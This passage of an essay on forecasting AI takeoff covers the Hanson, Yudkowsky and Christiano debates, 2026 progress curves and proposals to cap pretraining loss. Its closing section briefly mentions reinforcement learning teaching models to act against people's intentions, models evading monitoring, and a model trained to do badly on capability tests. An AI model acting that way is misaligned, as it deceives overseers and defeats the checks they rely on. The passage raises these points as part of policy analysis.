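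Yudkowsky asked how Hanson's rule would have worked before humans existed, when nobody could have tested any concept of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers of the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Yudkowsky also argued that passing a test on past data proves less than it seems to. For example, one theory in growth economics holds that new ideas come from combining old ones, so the number of possible ideas soon far exceeds what people can explore. The forecasts use only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people can exploit, so any other theory with that conclusion would fit the data equally well.

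He then asked how many new assumptions a model may contain before it counts as untested, since Hanson's em model also contained some. Hanson described that model as an early, crude attempt built on one of the simplest standard theories, in which productivity rises with practice. Hanson never said how many new assumptions would be too many, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The rule works better as a guide to how much confidence a prediction deserves. It gives good reason to distrust precise figures from a new theory, including Hanson's own doubling times for an em economy. It has less force against Yudkowsky's claim that growth should speed up by some unknown amount, because that claim needs much less theory.

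According to AI Impacts, a research group, Hanson has said that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates. In 2008 he also gave odds of between a quarter and a half that the next jump between growth modes would not roughly follow the earlier ones.

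### Choosing the reference class

Yudkowsky's other objection is that people who take the outside view disagree about which past cases to use. Kurzweil used the history of Moore's Law, and Hanson used the arrival of farming and industry. A commenter on the website Less Wrong grouped the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true by the commenter's count. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. These different sets of cases give forecasts ranging from no change to one of the largest changes in the planet's history.

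Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and takes the disagreement as a sign that the new case is too different from all the old ones. He admits that people also disagree about causal models, but says they can examine the proposed causes and work out how to check them. He does not know what to do next when there are two rival reference classes. He adds that predicting a doubling time of between a month and a year is overconfident because the range is so narrow.

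That last point is fair, given how much Hanson's range changed with the choice of formula. But Yudkowsky also concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that much can go wrong when a forecaster proposes curves that nobody can observe directly. His preferred method would need estimates of how much extra speed, extra size and better design each contribute to research, and in 2013 he did not think he had the data for a quantitative forecast. Hanson's forecast is at least specific enough to be proved wrong. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that within about a century the economy will shift, in under five years, to doubling every month or faster.

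### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

The argument resumed in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff. Christiano forecast that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Astral Codex Ten presents him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, but Hanson's forecast differs from his. In Hanson's illustration, a jump in growth first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Under the formula he used, the first one-year doubling would begin before any four-year doubling was complete, contrary to Christiano's forecast. Hanson was a gradualist mainly in that he expected the gains to spread through the whole economy instead of going to a single AI.

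In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected trends to stay smooth in the near term. Christiano expected steady growth to continue through the arrival of powerful AI, while Yudkowsky expected it to continue until a sudden catastrophe. Because their near-term expectations were so similar, they had trouble finding anything to bet on. They eventually settled on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. The result could provide little evidence about takeoff because their views on the question differed so little.

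Yudkowsky and Christiano also returned to reference classes. Yudkowsky pointed to nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane and the change from chimpanzees to humans, while Christiano pointed to ships, computers and chess programs, which had improved steadily. Christiano also gave a causal reason to set the chimpanzee case aside. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could release a great deal of unused ability. AI companies, however, try directly to make their systems useful and should find such easy gains early. Yudkowsky partly accepted this but doubted that it ruled out a sudden jump.

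For the Lucas critique, the most important disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is over how quickly the regime changes. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. If that stage lasts for years, research will pass gradually from humans to machines, and forecasters can see the old trends change as this happens. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean five days instead of five years. He compared AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average but grows without limit if each produces 1.001. Astral Codex Ten sided mostly with Christiano, arguing that programming assistants such as OpenAI's Codex were already making AI research a little easier without setting off an intelligence explosion.

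## AI progress curves as AI joins AI research

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021, AI contributed very little to AI research. By late 2026 it was doing a substantial part of that work at the leading companies, and the curves for two closely watched measures of progress had steepened. Yudkowsky's argument implies that progress curves will steepen once machines do the research, but new training methods, extra spending or a change in the tests could also steepen them.

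### Two curves that steepened

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure by timing skilled people on mostly software tasks and comparing those times with AI models' success rates on the same tasks. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The older doubling time would have given about seven hours by then. Lucas thought short-term forecasts were mostly safe because forecasters keep refitting their equations,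 and refitting would have corrected much of this error.

The other curve is OpenAI's pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power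 used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

Changes in measurement explain little of the steeper time-horizon curve. When METR replaced some of its tasks in January 2026, it combined the new estimates with its old ones for the earliest models, and the overall doubling time stayed at 196 days (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed doubling times by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test. That would make long tasks look shorter, so correcting for it would probably steepen the curve.

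A subtler problem is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Progress would therefore have seemed to speed up as models passed through that range. But the best models had already passed it by March 2025, so this effect cannot explain the rise in time horizons from one hour to 27 hours.

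The loss curve is less reliable. In 2024, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the published figures may not correct for this, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some real progress before 2026 and exaggerated the sevenfold ratio, but it could not by itself have made loss drop two years later.

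### What caused the breaks

The time-horizon curve steepened too early for AI labour to be the main cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after the January 2026 update, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. If the two estimates are comparable, the curve has not clearly steepened again since the change in 2024.

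Training did change in 2024. Companies began to use large-scale reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In this second stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress accelerated at about that time on three of four measures of capability. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. This is a break in the broad sense of the Lucas critique, since the process behind the curve changed, but it isn't the break Yudkowsky predicted.

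OpenAI's loss depends only on pretraining, so reinforcement learning cannot explain the break in its trend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on Less Wrong, suggests that the break came from catching up. On this account, human researchers fixed the problem, applied the ideas they had saved up, and used computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The published figures fit this explanation well, because loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Catching up would produce a burst of progress that soon fades, and a fit that starts in February 2026 covers too little time to show whether this one is fading.

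Better data could also explain a drop in loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. Their training runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the result shows only that a forecaster should not assume a drop in loss comes from better algorithms.

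### How much AI speeds up research

The best evidence on AI's own contribution comes from the AI company Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview its staff. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on an index that combines many test scores. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the index rose by about 29 points a year from October 2025, compared with about 15 before, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

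METR judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed how uncertain that figure was. Other causes probably also contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its grounds for ruling out compute, so outsiders can check the speed-up much better than its cause.

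The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its November forecast on these numbers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. This calculation uses METR's guess at AI's share as an input, so it doesn't measure that share independently. The 1.7 figure put Anthropic five months ahead of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

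Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from research labour and from experiments, which also need compute. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate for late 2026 to a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The two figures are close, but Cotra's rests on a chain of rough assumptions and the staff's on their impressions of their own productivity.

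In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI labour caused the faster rise in Anthropic's scores. OpenAI's scores on a similar public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI labour. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, so Anthropic may have had the speed-up from reasoning models later.

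In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to a related argument, that Anthropic's public models show one jump and otherwise unchanged progress. He replies that this account fails once the unreleased models are included. However, nostalgebraist proposes a lasting change of slope, which is a serious alternative because the unreleased models do not rule it out. The table lists the evidence we should expect to see from each cause.

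| Cause | What the curve should do next | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour | Keep steepening, unless ideas get harder to find just as fast | Slower progress by teams that have only older models |
| A new training method | Keep its new slope, or flatten as the easy gains run out | The same break at each company when it adopts the method |
| Faster growth in compute or spending | Flatten when that growth slows | Companies' records of compute and budgets |
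| Changed test tasks | Return to the old slope on the old tasks | Old and new models scored on one set of tasks |

The shape of the curve alone will probably not show whether AI labour or a new method caused the break. On Cotra's account, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, so a straight line after the break is compatible with either explanation. A company could learn more from a version of Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel, in which it gives some research teams last year's models and compares their progress with that of the rest.

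### Models that replace the curve with causes

Forecasters who distrust the progress curves can instead model how AI speeds up AI research. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought analysed a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI improves AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. The crucial parameter, r, measures the returns to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when accumulated research effort doubles.

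Suppose AI does all the research and twice the efficiency means twice as much research on the same chips. Each doubling of accumulated effort requires twice as much work as the last, but the AI workforce doing it has grown by a factor of 2^r. The time needed therefore changes with each doubling by a factor of

2^(1 − r)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, the same threshold that applies to the power of knowledge in the calculation about ems and Moore's Law. Forethought's estimates of r ran from about 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling of effort takes 13% less time than the one before. At 0.4, it takes 52% longer, so progress slows. Because the range includes both outcomes, the model shows that an explosion depends on r but not whether one would happen.

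Ege Erdil, a researcher on AI and economic growth, objects that research also needs compute for experiments. AI researchers who think faster on the same chips would spend more of their time waiting for results, just as ems would wait for test wafers. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling labour on fixed chips produces only 41% more research effort. The factor becomes 2^(1 − r/2), which raises the threshold for r to 2. A value of 1.2 would then be too low, unless the estimate already allows for scarce experiments. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The host's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation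 as 2040.

Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, replies in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that extra labour has already roughly doubled progress at Anthropic without running into a compute limit. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the objection, which some economists hold, but that compute could still become a limit later. The reply is sound but limited, because AI companies were still adding compute at the time, so Anthropic's record doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed.

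The Lucas critique applies to r as well. Its estimates come from a period when humans did the research and compute grew quickly, but the model applies them to a period when AI does the research and compute stays constant. Dominic Coey makes this objection to a growth model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, saying that its parameters may not be structural either. Replacing a curve with a causal model therefore moves the problem to the model's parameters, where it is easier to examine because a critic can say which parameter should change and why.

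Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. Past estimates of r, the returns to software research, may attribute to researchers some gains that depended on growing compute, and those gains would stop if compute stopped growing. Davidson expects the error to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and their compute grows only a little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

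Recent AI progress suggests that r can change. Davidson thinks part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, so the same research effort achieved more than expected. If so, r rose while humans still led the research, and forecasters have no strong reason to expect it to stay constant when AI takes over the research.

Progress can also fall below its earlier trend. Cotra argues that before AI contributed much, growth in hiring and compute just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If investors stopped funding that growth, progress would slow unless AI labour made up the difference. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small part of their compute budgets. The slowdown had not appeared in the time-horizon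 data by November 2026.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures as part of a policy proposal. He wants AI developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he predicts further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

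Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his example that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

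Kaplan also thinks that companies could game the measure by training in ways that worsen the loss with almost no effect on the model's capabilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Even without gaming, it is difficult to compare companies' models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a shared limit on loss per token than OpenAI's would.

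Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's argument is very close to Lucas's, though Kaplan does not present it as a Lucas critique. A lower loss has been a sign of a more capable model partly because companies had strong reasons to reduce it. A limit would give them a reason to keep the loss high and look for capability elsewhere, so the old relationship between loss and capability would no longer hold. The narrow reading applies here, as it does to the Phillips curve, because people change their decisions in response to a new policy.

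In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a limit on pretraining, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve. The estimate comes from a time when companies were free to work on pretraining. Under a limit, they would move staff and compute to reinforcement learning, which would probably raise the figure. But some of the past gains may have come from learning from stronger models with better pretraining, and a limit would slow those gains too.

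Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because it would slow development for a time and companies could tighten the rules later. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress would jump when the limit ended. They suggest also restricting research on pretraining algorithms. Kaplan would instead track loss, the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company could not get around a limit on the capability of finished models just by switching to reinforcement learning, but it might still train a model to do badly on the tests.
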